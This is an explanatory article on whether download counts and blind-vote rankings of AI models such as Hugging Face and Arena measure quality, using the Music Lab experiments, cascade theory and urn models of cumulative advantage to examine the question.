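# Does popularity track quality in AI model leaderboards? What experiments on cultural markets show

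## How votes and downloads are used to rank AI systems

A leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI models by some score. On many leaderboards the score comes from an exam. Sayed and Schuldt (2025), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, describe an early example, the Open LLM Leaderboard, which gave every model the same questions in the same order. Other rankings instead count people's choices, such as which models programmers download or which of two answers website visitors prefer.

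Popularity is how often people choose an item, as measured by downloads, likes, share of use or votes won. Quality is how well an item does what people want it for. The two are surely related, since a model that produced gibberish would win few votes. People disagree about how closely they are related, and whether that depends on which measure of popularity is used.

### Choices made in the open

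A provider is the company or group that makes a model and submits it to a leaderboard. Some providers keep their models on their own servers and sell access. Others publish the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so that anyone can download the model and run it. They usually share these open-weight models on a model hub, a site where people search for and download models. Hugging Face, the best-known hub, shows each model's download count and likes, and keeps a trending list that favours recent activity.

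Share of use also covers closed models. OpenRouter, a service that routes customers' requests to models from many providers, publishes how much text each model handles. With all of these counts, people know which model they are choosing and can usually see how popular it already is.

Download counts are most useful to people who want an open-weight model to build on. In Sayed and Schuldt's medical example, a hospital that wants software to summarise cases would usually train a published model further rather than train one from scratch, and a hub holds far more candidates than the hospital could test. Sayed and Schuldt treat downloads and likes as community endorsements, to be considered alongside benchmark results and the provider's description of the model.

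In a snapshot of Hugging Face from 30 September 2025, the most downloaded language model was GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which is tiny by current standards. GPT-2 is not the best model on the site, but it can rank first because a download count records requests for a model's files, which people and programs make for many reasons.

Likes give a different order again. The five most downloaded models in the snapshot were these:

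| Model | Downloads (millions) | Rank by downloads | Likes | Rank by likes | Difference in rank, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 11.6 | 1 | 2,958 | 2 | 1 |
| OPT-125M | 8.1 | 2 | 218 | 5 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 8.1 | 3 | 311 | 4 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 7.2 | 4 | 4,689 | 1 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.2 | 5 | 806 | 3 | 4 |

A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, on a scale from -1 to 1. Identical orders give 1, exactly reversed orders give -1, and unrelated orders give a value near 0. The common version, Spearman's, squares each item's difference in rank and adds up the squares. For *n* items without ties, the correlation is 1 minus six times that sum, divided by *n*(*n*² − 1). Here the squares add up to 24 and *n* is 5, so the result is 1 − 144/120, or -0.2. For comparison, two lists of five that are identical except for one swapped pair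 of neighbours have a correlation of 0.9.

Likes and downloads hardly agree among these five models, and their correlation across the snapshot's whole top ten is 0.01. This is weak evidence about Hugging Face in general, because the ten models come from the top of one list and all have high download counts. The two measures could still agree well across the rest of the catalogue. But the snapshot does show that "the popular models" is ambiguous even on a single site.

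### Blind votes

Arena is a public website where visitors compare AI models by blind vote. A visitor types a request and gets answers side by side from two unnamed models. The visitor then votes for one answer, calls it a tie or marks both as bad, and the site reveals which models wrote them only after the vote. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, studied 135,634 of these votes, which covered 53 models between April and July 2025. In 27.5% of cases the voter picked no winner.

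Arena uses the votes to compute a rating for each model, roughly by giving more credit for beating strong opponents than weak ones. Arena's (2026) text ranking of 22 November covered 427 models and was based on 9,241,799 votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 1,527 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was eighth with 1,502, one point behind Claude Opus 4.6, a much older model from the same company. One point is too little to separate two models, but it is a bit surprising that they are level. Perhaps the newer model is no better at everyday chat, which this ranking covers, or perhaps it is better in ways that voters don't notice or don't reward.

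Providers were testing models on the site well before 2026. By April 2025 it had hosted more than 300 tests of unreleased models, according to Arena's list of posts (2026). That August, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image was on the site under the codename "Nano-Banana". In January 2026, The Next Web (2026) reported that developers and labs were consulting the rankings before releases and product decisions. Few other tests could add entries as fast as Arena now does. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists at least fourteen models or variants added to its rankings between 13 and 16 October.

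Buyers and investors read the rankings too. The text page of November 2026 also recommends models to buyers, with one pick for "near-frontier performance" at a tenth of the price and another at a hundredth. In April 2026 the bank MUFG circulated *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026), a table with Claude Opus 4.6 in first place. According to a source note under the heading, the order comes from users' prompts and votes. But the heading itself reads only "Global AI LM Rankings", and a hurried client could easily take the table for a ranking of which models are best at everything.

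The Next Web wrote in January that Arena measures whether people prefer an answer, not whether it is factually correct. Jung and colleagues make a related complaint, that people use these preference judgments in ways that obscure what they were meant to cover. They also point out that leaderboards guide decisions about which models to deploy, so misreading them can do practical harm.

### Arena as a company

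Arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It was one of several projects run by LMSYS, a research collective, which moved it to its own website, lmarena.ai, in 2024 (*Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*). In spring 2025 some of the researchers started a company to run it as LMArena, and in May they announced 100 million dollars of seed funding. The company renamed itself Arena on 28 January 2026, saying it had "outgrown the 'LM'", which stood for language model. By then it also ranked systems that make images and video.

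Voting on Arena is free. The company makes its money from AI Evaluations, a service it launched on 16 September 2025, which sells AI labs and other businesses detailed reports on how models perform with Arena's users. According to the research firm Sacra, customers pay by the number of comparisons, votes and prompts their tests use, so Arena earns more when providers test more models.

In June 2026 Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, announced in *$100M in eight months* that annualized revenue had passed $100 million. An annualized figure scales revenue from a recent short period up to a full year, so Arena had not necessarily taken in that much money. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that revenue had more than tripled since December. She also noted that it was not recurring, because customers pay for what they consume, and that a period with few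 model releases could shrink it.

On 9 October 2026, the Turkish technology site Webrazzi reported in *Arena, 3,1 milyar dolar değerleme üzerinden 200 milyon dolar yatırım aldı* (2026) that Arena had raised $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation, in a round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures. Arena's valuation in January had been $1.7 billion, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026), which attributed the demand to companies looking for benchmarks to choose among competing models.

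The site's total vote count is a poor guide to how much evidence supports a particular ranking. Angelopoulos counted more than 82 million votes in June, while Constantin reported just over 10 million evaluations in an article published the same day. Five months later, the text ranking used about 9.2 million votes. Most of the 82 million votes probably belong to the rankings for images, video and web design, or never entered a public ranking.

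Arena no longer bases all its rankings on votes. Agent Arena, which covers models doing long tasks with software tools, is meant to measure whether they complete the task and how often they make things up. The company also released an Alignment Index alongside its October funding, intended to measure how AI departs from human values in real use. The questions about popularity apply to the rankings that still depend on blind votes, especially the text ranking.

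The labs that pay Arena for evaluations also compete on its public leaderboard. This gives the company reasons to keep its largest customers happy, although it also has a strong reason to keep the measurements it sells credible. LMArena promised providers a "neutral, trustworthy platform without exclusivity" and said that commercial success should never come at the expense of the community's trust.

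### The argument against popularity rankings

There is a well-known line of research on music and other cultural markets which suggests that popularity is a bad guide to quality. Applied to AI, the argument goes like this:

1. In cultural markets, cumulative advantage shapes popularity: an early lead itself brings further gains.
2. Popularity therefore tracks quality only weakly.
3. AI models become popular in the same way.
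4. So rankings of AI models by popularity are poor measures of their quality.

This argument is plausible, and may well be right for download counts, but it assumes that cumulative advantage changes the order of a ranking as well as the margins. Suppose that three models would get 50%, 30% and 20% of choices among people who cannot see what others chose. (This share is an item's appeal.) If people could see the counts and tended to follow the leader, the shares might become 80%, 15% and 5%. The leader's margin would be much larger, but the order would be the same, so the rank correlation between appeal and popularity would still be 1. Cumulative advantage spoils a ranking only when the early lead goes to the wrong item, for instance through luck or a head start. Luck can evidently affect which items become popular, since in an online experiment called Music Lab, separate groups of listeners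 who could see their own group's downloads turned different songs into hits.

Popularity can also be a weak guide to quality without any cumulative advantage. One reason is exposure, meaning how often people see or try an item. A model that is the default in a widely used app will get more use than a better one that few have heard of, even if no user ever looks at a popularity count. Price and size also matter, since the best open-weight model is no use to someone whose computer can't run it. And sometimes people can't tell a good answer from a bad one. A low correlation between popularity and quality therefore doesn't by itself show that people have been copying each other.

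The biggest doubt is whether AI models become popular in the same way as songs. The parallel is fairly close for public download counts, because people browsing a hub can see them and sort by them, which puts the models that are already popular at the top of the page. Blind votes look very different. Voters see no names or counts, so they can't copy each other, and Arena decides which two models answer. A model's rating depends on how often it beats the opponents it meets, so a famous model gains nothing just because more people come looking for it. Voters might still recognise a model from its writing style, but that seems likely to influence them much less than a visible download count would.

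Rankings based on Arena's blind votes could be free of cumulative advantage and still measure quality badly if voters prefer confident, agreeable answers to correct ones. A provider might also find ways to raise its rating without helping its users. These problems have little to do with the music experiments, and hiding download counts would not fix them.

The two signals also affect each other. If a high Arena ranking persuades companies to adopt a model, as Jung and colleagues' remark about deployment decisions implies, the model's share of use will rise partly because of the votes. Agreement between votes and usage is therefore weaker evidence of quality than it appears, because the two are not independent.

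The argument's conclusion also depends on whose purposes "quality" refers to. The hospital in Sayed and Schuldt's example needs case summaries that leave out nothing important, while a visitor to Arena may want help with a web page or some amusement. A ranking that serves the visitor well could be nearly useless to the hospital.

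## Cumulative advantage in the Music Lab experiments

The argument against popularity rankings begins with the claim that cumulative advantage shapes popularity in cultural markets. The best-known evidence comes from Music Lab, a website where three Columbia University researchers ran experiments in 2004 and 2005. When visitors could see what others had downloaded, the hits got bigger and harder to predict. It is less clear how far this makes popularity a bad guide to quality.

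### Merton and the Matthew effect

The term "cumulative advantage" comes from the study of scientists. In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the sociologist Robert K. Merton drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who said that when a famous scientist and an unknown one write a paper together, or make the same discovery separately, the famous one gets most of the credit. Merton named this the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew that begins "For unto every one that hath shall be given". He linked it to a wider principle of cumulative advantage, by which the rich get richer. For instance, universities known for excellent research receive more money and attract better students, which helps them do more excellent research.

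Twenty years later, in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II*, Merton repeated his admission that Zuckerman should have been co-author of the 1968 paper, which is therefore a fair example of the effect it describes. He also added that the gaps widen only until some other process dampens them.

The second essay includes a case that comes close to a fair test of cumulative advantage. The geneticist Richard Lewontin and the biochemist J. L. Hubby published two joint papers back to back in one journal, swapping the order of their names. Other scientists cited the paper with Lewontin's name first about 525 times and the other about 310 times. Lewontin and Hubby thought this was because Lewontin was better known among the geneticists who read the papers. But the more cited paper applied to natural populations a method that the other described, so readers may have found it more useful. Most apparent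 cases of cumulative advantage are open to the same doubt, because winners usually differ from losers in some way that could explain their success.

### Two rival explanations

In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen explained unequal success without assuming that people copy each other's choices. A recording by the best singer costs about as much as one by the tenth best, so nearly everyone can buy the best. Small differences in talent then bring large differences in reward. The curve relating quality to success is convex, meaning that it gets steeper towards the top.

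Salganik and Watts (2009) point out in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* that experts are not good at spotting hits. Eight publishers rejected the first Harry Potter book, and MCA Records spent $2.2 million on the singer Carly Hennessy's first album, which sold 378 copies in its first three months. We would expect experts to do better if Rosen's account were the whole story, but these examples don't refute it, since publishers and record companies might just be bad judges of what the public likes.

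Another explanation is that people copy earlier choosers because doing so is rational. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) defines an informational cascade as a situation in which someone who has seen what earlier people did is better off doing the same, whatever their own information suggests.

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple version. Ann, Bob and Carol decide in turn whether to adopt a product that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has a private hint about the product and sees the earlier choices, but not the others' hints.

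1. Ann follows her hint, so her choice reveals it.
2. If Bob's hint agrees with Ann's choice, he does what she did. If it disagrees, the two hints cancel out, and the model assumes that he follows his own. Either way, his choice reveals his hint too.
3. If Ann and Bob both adopted, Carol can infer two favourable hints. She should adopt even if her own hint is unfavourable, since it is outnumbered.
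4. Carol's choice therefore tells the next person nothing new. He faces the same decision as she did, and so does everyone after him.

Suppose each hint is right 70% of the time. Ann and Bob both get the right hint in 49% of cases and both get the wrong one in 9%. Otherwise their choices cancel out and the next pair starts over. A cascade almost certainly forms eventually, and it is wrong in 9 cases out of 58, or about 16%. That is lower than the 30% error rate of one person alone, but a thousand people who pooled their hints would almost never be wrong.

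A cascade is one way for an early lead to bring further gains. Each person wants to make the same correct choice and at some point ignores their own information. Because a cascade rests on so little information, a modest piece of public news can overturn it, even after thousands of people have joined. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast this with cases in which people enjoy conforming or gain from it directly. In those cases, a bandwagon gets harder to stop the longer it runs.

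Salganik and Watts mention that people like to have songs and books in common with their friends, which gives them a reason to choose what their friends choose. They also suggest that people use popularity as a shortcut when there are too many products to try. Both motives lead people to imitate, so Salganik and Watts didn't need to know which one was at work.

### Rerunning history

Sales figures can't show whether Harry Potter succeeded partly by luck or only because it was what people wanted. To find out, Salganik and Watts suggest, we would have to go back to the day of publication and run history again several times. If the book became a hit every time, its success would seem to come from the book itself, but if it became a hit only sometimes, chance must have played a part.

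For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a small market and recruited 14,341 people, mostly through Bolt, a website popular with American teenagers. Experiment 1 ran from October to December 2004 with 7,149 participants, and Experiment 2 ran from December 2004 to March 2005 with another 7,192.

The researchers needed songs that nobody knew. They took a random sample of about 200 bands from a music-hosting site and dropped those that had toured widely or had too many visits to their pages. Of the 133 bands they emailed, 51 agreed to take part. The researchers used 48, the most that would fit legibly on a screen. A student-radio DJ and Bolt's music editor recognised none of them. Participants' own reports were less reliable, because about 14% said they had heard of Peter on Fire, a band the researchers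 had invented.

Each visitor saw a menu of songs and could click on one to hear it. While it played, the visitor rated it from one to five stars, and then chose whether to download it. Visitors could hear as many songs as they liked. They listened to nearly four on average, but the median participant listened to one and downloaded nothing.

The site randomly assigned a fifth of the visitors to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs, and split the rest equally at random among eight "worlds". Visitors to a world also saw how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song, but they didn't know that other worlds existed. Every world had the same 48 songs, began with all counts at zero and received about 700 people. If different songs became hits in different worlds, neither the songs nor the kind of people in each world could explain it.

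Experiment 1 showed the songs in a grid, in a new random order for each visitor. Experiment 2 showed them in a single column. In the eight worlds, the most downloaded song was at the top of the column, while the independent group saw the songs in random order.

Running the experiment on the open web made it hard to keep the worlds separate. Salganik and colleagues excluded data from people who had heard about a particular song from a friend or had come to the site through one of the bands. When two bands posted links to the experiment, the researchers had them remove the links. Any information that still passed between worlds would probably have made their results more alike, making success look more predictable than it was.

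### How to measure inequality and unpredictability

Both measures start from a song's market share, its downloads divided by all downloads in that world.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality. It is the average difference in share between two songs, scaled so that 0 means that every song has the same share and values near 1 mean that one song has nearly everything. If *S* is the number of songs and *mᵢ* the share of song *i*, the formula is:

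*G* = [(1/*S*²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |*mᵢ* − *mⱼ*|] ÷ [2 × average share]

Since the shares add up to 1, the average share is 1/*S*, and the formula simplifies to Σᵢ Σⱼ |*mᵢ* − *mⱼ*| ÷ 2*S*.

If three songs have shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the differences between them are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, which add up to 0.6. The double sum counts each pair twice, giving 1.2, and dividing by 6 gives a Gini coefficient of 0.2. If the shares are 80%, 15% and 5%, the differences add up to 1.5 and the coefficient is 0.5. The coefficient would be the same if the songs swapped shares.

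Unpredictability is about whether the same songs win each time. For each song, take every possible pair of worlds, find the difference between the song's shares in the two worlds, and average these differences. With *W* worlds there are *W*(*W* − 1)/2 pairs, so the unpredictability of song *i* is:

*uᵢ* = Σ |share of *i* in one world − share of *i* in the other| ÷ [*W*(*W* − 1)/2]

The overall measure, *U*, is the average of *uᵢ* over all the songs. Here is an example with three songs and three worlds:

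| Song | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Differences (1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3) | *uᵢ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 15% | 0, 0.65, 0.65 | 0.43 |
| B | 15% | 15% | 80% | 0, 0.65, 0.65 | 0.43 |
| C | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

*U* is the average of the last column, about 0.29. All three worlds have the same inequality, with a Gini coefficient of 0.5, but the winner differs between them. If A had won with 80% in every world, *U* would have been 0. With 48 songs, *U* can't exceed about 0.04, because the average share is only about 2%.

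Some variation between worlds is due to chance. A typical world in Experiment 1 had about 830 downloads, or 17 per song, so a few keen fans could make a visible difference. To allow for this, the researchers made the independent group twice as large as each world, split it at random into halves of about 700 people and measured how much the halves differed. They repeated the split 1,000 times and averaged the differences. Unpredictability in the eight worlds counted as an effect of social influence only if it exceeded this baseline.

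### What happened in Experiments 1 and 2

People did follow the counts, and much more so when the menu was sorted. Salganik and Watts give the figures:

| | Experiment 1 (random grid) | Experiment 2 (sorted column) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of hearing the most popular song | about 20% | almost 50% |
| Chance of hearing a middling song | about 7% | about 5% |
| Gini coefficient, independent group | 0.24 | 0.19 |
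| Gini coefficient, eight worlds | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

In both experiments, all eight worlds were more unequal than the independent group. Every world in Experiment 2 was also more unequal than the most unequal world in Experiment 1. Salganik and Watts compare this difference to the difference in income inequality between fairly equal countries such as France and much less equal ones such as Nigeria.

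In both experiments, success was also less predictable in the worlds than in the split halves of the independent group (p < 0.01). Rosen's explanation can't account for this, since the songs and the mix of people were the same each time. The worlds differed from one another by more than chance would explain, and the only difference between them and the independent group was the information about earlier downloads.

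Unpredictability was about 50% higher in Experiment 2 than in Experiment 1. In 2006, Salganik and colleagues treated this as evidence that stronger social influence makes success more unpredictable. Salganik and Watts later put the p-value at about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The evidence is suggestive, but it is also weakened by the lack of random assignment between the two experiments. Because the researchers had recruited from different parts of Bolt, 36% of the participants in Experiment 1 were female, compared with 74% in Experiment 2. The researchers doubted that this difference mattered much.

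The sorted column made the counts more noticeable, but it also put the popular songs where people would see them first. Epstein, Groh and colleagues (2021) note in *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* that the original design can't separate these two effects. They cite a later experiment by Hogg and Lerman in which an item's position had about twice the effect of social influence. So some of the apparent trust in the crowd may just be people clicking on whatever is at the top.

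### Did the best songs win?

The researchers measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent group, which Salganik and Watts later called its appeal. On average, songs with more appeal did better in the eight worlds. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other outcome was possible.

The best songs were the most unpredictable in market share, and might win a large share in one world and a modest one in another. Middling songs were the most unpredictable in rank, which makes sense because each song had so few downloads that a handful more or fewer could move one in the middle of the table a long way up or down.

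The experiments also show that Rosen's explanation of inequality is incomplete. Success rose faster than quality near the top in both experiments, roughly as he described. But the curve was steeper at the top in Experiment 2, although the songs were the same. Salganik and colleagues concluded that at least some of the steepness came from social influence rather than people's existing tastes.

Salganik and Watts tried to predict the market shares in each world of Experiment 2 and added up the errors over all 48 songs. Guessing that every song would get an equal share gave a total error of 0.77. Using the shares from the independent group, much as a record company might test songs in advance, reduced this to 0.65, an improvement of only 16%.

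This result looks bad for popularity as a guide to quality partly because the measure penalises wrong margins as well as wrong order. In the three-song example, suppose the independent shares are 50%, 30% and 20% and the shares in a world are 80%, 15% and 5%. The independent shares predict the order perfectly, but by this measure they improve on an equal-shares guess by only 36%. People need the margins to forecast sales, but they mostly need just the order to judge which song is better.

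The order of the songs was more stable, at least on average. Salganik and Watts averaged each song's rank over the eight worlds of each experiment, and the two sets of averages correlated at 0.93, so luck didn't consistently raise the wrong songs. But averaging over eight worlds removes much of the luck, and in a real market we can observe only one world.

The effect of luck may also fade with time. The project's data are all public, according to Salganik's project page, *musiclab*, and other researchers have reanalyzed them. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, describe a 2022 reanalysis by Van de Rijt, which found that popularity moved closer to appeal as choices accumulated. They also tested whether a song's share among the first 30 people in a world predicted its later share there better than its appeal did. It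 did so only in Experiment 2, where the menu was sorted by downloads.

This is in some tension with the original papers, which report that inequality and unpredictability had roughly levelled off by the end and would probably not have changed much with more visitors. Both could be true if the worlds were correcting themselves only slowly. Each world had 700 people, so it's hard to say what would have happened after 70,000.

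### Other crowds

Teenagers may be unusually likely to follow each other, so the researchers ran Experiment 3 with different participants. In March and April 2005 they emailed people who had taken part in an unrelated online study, and 2,930 people participated. They were older, more often male and more international than those in Experiment 2, and had somewhat different tastes. The songs were again listed in a sorted column, but there were only two worlds and one independent group.

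The main results held. Success was more unequal in both worlds than in the independent group, and about as unequal as in the worlds of Experiment 2. It was also less predictable when people could see the counts (p < 0.01), as before. Success seems to have been more predictable than in Experiment 2, though with two worlds there is only one pair to compare. Salganik and Watts suspect that this was because people in the worlds of Experiment 3 listened to an average of 7.2 songs each, compared with 3.5 in Experiment 2, so good songs were less likely to go unnoticed.

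This is a guess made after the fact, but it fits with a later experiment by Antenore and colleagues, which Epstein and colleagues describe. That experiment used only ten songs, so that participants could try them all, and found no effect of social influence. It also took place in a supervised laboratory, which may have made people concentrate more than they would at home.

Epstein and colleagues replaced the songs with AI-generated pictures of hybrid animals. Visitors voted for the animals they liked in sixteen separate worlds, and in half of the worlds they could see earlier votes. Again, seeing the votes made success more unequal and less predictable.

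Hashemi and colleagues used language models in place of people. They created 168,480 agents from 13 models and gave each one a personality and a taste in music. Each agent picked four of 48 new songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. Among models that don't reason step by step before answering, success was more than twice as unpredictable as among the humans in Music Lab. Among reasoning models, it was only modestly more unpredictable than among humans on average. With a sorted list, success was slightly more predictable among GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents than among people.

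The results are only loosely comparable with those for humans, since the agents read lyrics instead of hearing music and had to pick exactly four songs. Models that scored higher on a general ability index herded less, so today's best models may copy each other less than most of the models tested did.

### How far the results carry over

Salganik and colleagues cautioned that Music Lab was unlike a real market. It had only 48 songs and no advertising, critics or radio. Each person could take part only once and couldn't discuss the songs with others. The researchers suspected that these differences made social influence weaker than it is in real life, and predicted that a longer list of songs would make success more unequal and less predictable.

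They are probably right about the number of songs, given what happened with ten. The effect of advertising is harder to guess. Advertising can make a mediocre song a hit, but companies presumably prefer to promote songs they expect people to like, and sometimes they will be right.

Another difference Salganik and Watts mention is that their list of songs never changed. All 48 started from zero on the same day, so any early lead came from the first few visitors. In most real markets, new products keep arriving and have to compete with older ones that already have a following, as every new open-weight model on Hugging Face has to compete with GPT-2.

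## Whether popularity changes what people try or how they judge it

A visitor to Music Lab decided whether to listen to a song and then whether to download it. The download counts could have affected either decision. If they changed only which songs people tried, the download decisions of those who listened are still good evidence about the songs, but not if the counts changed those decisions too.

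Suppose 1,000 people hear song A and 300 download it, while 200 people hear song B and 120 download it. A has far more downloads, but its approval rate once tried, meaning the share of people who chose it after trying it, is 30%, compared with 60% for B. A leads only because more people heard it, and anyone who knows how many people heard each song can correct for that by dividing downloads by listeners. Dividing wouldn't help if people had liked A partly because they knew it was popular, since the 30% would itself be too high.

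### A two-step model

Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, argued that popularity affected which songs people tried, but not whether they then downloaded them. In their model of Music Lab, a listener picks a song based on its title, screen position and download count. The listener then downloads it with a probability that depends only on the song, and either leaves or picks another song.

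The model requires two numbers for each song, which Krumme and colleagues took from the independent group. The first is the approval rate among people who tried the song. The second is the song's share of all listens, which reflects how attractive its title was to people who had little other information. They call this share the song's appeal, but "title pull" is a clearer name because it measures listens, not downloads.

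In the notation of *Popularity Signals in Trial-Offer Markets with Social Influence and Position Bias* (2015), the chance that the next listen goes to song *i* is:

*Pᵢ* = *vᵢ*(α*aᵢ* + *dᵢ*) ÷ Σⱼ *vⱼ*(α*aⱼ* + *dⱼ*)

Here *vᵢ* is the visibility of the song's position, *aᵢ* is its title pull, and *dᵢ* is its number of downloads so far. The constant α sets how much title pull counts compared with downloads.

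This is a type of Pólya urn, a standard model in probability theory. If we leave position aside, the urn starts with α balls. Each song has its own colour, and songs with more attractive titles start with more balls. Each listener draws a ball, hears the song of that colour and puts the ball back. Anyone who downloads the song also adds a new ball of its colour, which makes later listeners more likely to hear it.

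Krumme and colleagues got the best fit with α = 900 for Experiment 1 and α = 200 for Experiment 2. A larger α means weaker social influence, because each download adds a ball to an urn that already holds more of them. An average song starts with about 19 balls when α is 900 but only about 4 when α is 200, so four early downloads in Experiment 2 could roughly double a song's chance of being heard.

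With these values, the model came fairly close to the real results. In Experiment 2, the average Gini coefficient was 0.52 in the simulated worlds and 0.51 in the real ones. In Experiment 1, it was 0.40 and 0.35. This isn't strong evidence for the two-step account, because Krumme and colleagues chose α to match the inequality and unpredictability they were trying to explain. A model in which popularity also affected people's judgments might have fitted just as well.

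Their more direct argument is that the appeal of a song's title was unrelated to how much people liked the song (R² = 0.012 across the 48 songs), from which they infer that social influence didn't affect how people perceived quality. But these figures come from the independent group, where nobody saw any counts. They show that songs with attractive titles weren't better liked, not whether seeing counts changed people's judgments.

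*Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues, 2017) provides better evidence. It reports a similar experiment with ten science news stories, which recorded who opened each story and who then recommended it. Showing readers how popular the stories were made no detectable difference to how often they recommended the stories they opened, and neither did a story's position on the page. But the 1,621 readers were spread over ten stories and four conditions, leaving only about 40 readers per story in each condition, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect on judgment.

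### How a better song catches up

If popularity affects only exposure, a bad start needn't be permanent. Suppose two songs have equally appealing titles and equally visible positions, and α is 200, so each song starts with 100 balls. Of those who hear the better song, 60% download it, compared with 30% for the worse one. Suppose also that, by extraordinary luck, the first 100 downloads all go to the worse song.

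The worse song now has 200 of the 300 balls, so the next listener will hear it with a probability of two thirds. But people who hear it are only half as likely to download it. The chance that the next listen produces a download of the worse song is 2/3 × 30%, or 20%, and for the better song it is 1/3 × 60%, also 20%. From here on, the better song gets at least half of the new downloads. The table gives the average course of events, updating the odds after every 100 downloads:

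| Downloads, better song | Downloads, worse song | Better song's share of listens | Better song's share of the next 100 downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 33% | 50% |
| 50 | 150 | 38% | 55% |
| 105 | 195 | 41% | 58% |
| 163 | 237 | 44% | 61% |
| 223 | 277 | 46% | 63% |
| 287 | 313 | 48% | 65% |
| 352 | 348 | 50% | 67% |

The better song takes the lead after about 600 more downloads. Listeners also do better over time, with downloads rising from 40 per 100 listens in the first row to 45 in the last. Krumme and colleagues found the same kind of improvement when they ran their simulation of Experiment 2 for 100,000 listens, about forty times as many as a world in the actual experiment had. Downloads rose from about 39 to about 51 per 100 listens, so the simulated listeners were spending more of their time on songs they liked.

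In the long simulation with social influence, unpredictability fell from 0.012 to about 0.008, so luck still affected the results. Without social influence, it fell almost to zero. Social influence also made inequality grow over the long run, to a Gini coefficient of 0.69. A longer run would therefore have made Music Lab more rewarding for listeners, but the market shares would still have depended partly on what the first few hundred people did.

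Van Hentenryck, Abeliuk and colleagues (2015), in *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, proved a stronger result for the same kind of urn. If the songs stay in fixed positions, with the most approved song in the most visible one, that song eventually takes the whole market, regardless of the songs' titles and early luck. Its balls multiply faster than any other song's, which outweighs any head start given enough time.

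The proof requires the songs to differ in approval. Van Hentenryck and colleagues show that when two songs are equally good and equally visible, their shares settle at a random split. Nothing pulls the split back towards 50:50, so one song's early lead can last forever.

It also matters that the positions don't follow popularity. In the two-song example, suppose the more downloaded song always goes at the top of the page, where it gets three times as many listens as it otherwise would. The better song's share of the next downloads would be 25% instead of 50%. That is less than the third of the balls it already has, so it would fall further behind and probably never recover. This is an extreme case, because in a long list the gap in visibility between one position and the next is usually small, and a good song can climb one position at a time.

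*Popularity Signals in Trial-Offer Markets with Social Influence and Position Bias* considers what happens if people respond more or less strongly to popularity. Its model leaves out title pull and raises each item's market share to a power. If the power is below 1, large leads count for less than their full size, and early luck has no lasting effect. With a power of one half, for example, our two songs would end up with 80% and 20% of the market however they started. If the power is above 1, the leader attracts more than its share of attention, and the winner depends on how the market starts. With a power of 2, the better song would tend to lose all its market share if that share ever fell below a third.

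### When the score changes the verdict

All the hopeful results above assume that people judge what they try on its merits. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested this assumption in *Social Influence Bias* (2013), using a news site where users could vote comments up or down. According to MIT News, the experiment lasted five months and covered 101,281 comments, and the researchers randomly gave some of them a single up-vote or down-vote.

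An early up-vote made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote the comment up. If 10 in every 100 viewers would otherwise have done so, about 13 now did. The effect built up, and these comments ended with ratings 25% higher on average. According to *Meta*, a post about the experiment on the forum LessWrong, the site didn't sort comments by popularity. The extra vote therefore didn't move a comment to a better place on the page, so exposure can't easily explain the effect.

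Alternatively, the up-vote might have changed who voted rather than what anyone thought. A comment that already has a vote might attract cheerful people who vote everything up. Taylor explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (2013) that the researchers could check this because they observed the same users many times. They found little sign that different types of people were voting, but the proportion of up-votes rose within groups of users. The manipulated comments also drew more votes overall, so some of the 25% probably came from extra attention. Taylor concludes that changed opinions were at least one significant part of the effect.

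Some people followed down-votes and others corrected them, so the two responses roughly cancelled out over time. MIT News also reports that positive herding appeared under politics, business, and culture and society, but not under economics, IT, fun or general news. Matthew Jackson, an economist at Stanford, asked whether this had to do with how subjective a topic is. Subjectivity could matter because people who can check an answer have less reason to rely on what others thought of it.

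*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) reports a later experiment on Reddit. Random up-votes raised the final scores of posts by 11% on average but didn't have this effect on comments. Random down-votes lowered the scores of comments by 37%, whereas the earlier experiment had found that they did no lasting harm. The results may differ because the two sites had different users. Reddit also gives well-rated material better positions, so a vote there can change how many people see an item as well as how they judge it, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

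Popularity seems to sway voters on a news site more than listeners in Music Lab, perhaps because voters see a comment's score while they read it and have nothing at stake when they vote. Someone who downloads a song has to decide whether they want to keep it, and they have just spent a few minutes hearing it, so they have more to go on than other people's opinions. But this is a guess, and it would be rash to assume that people judge an item independently just because they have tried it.

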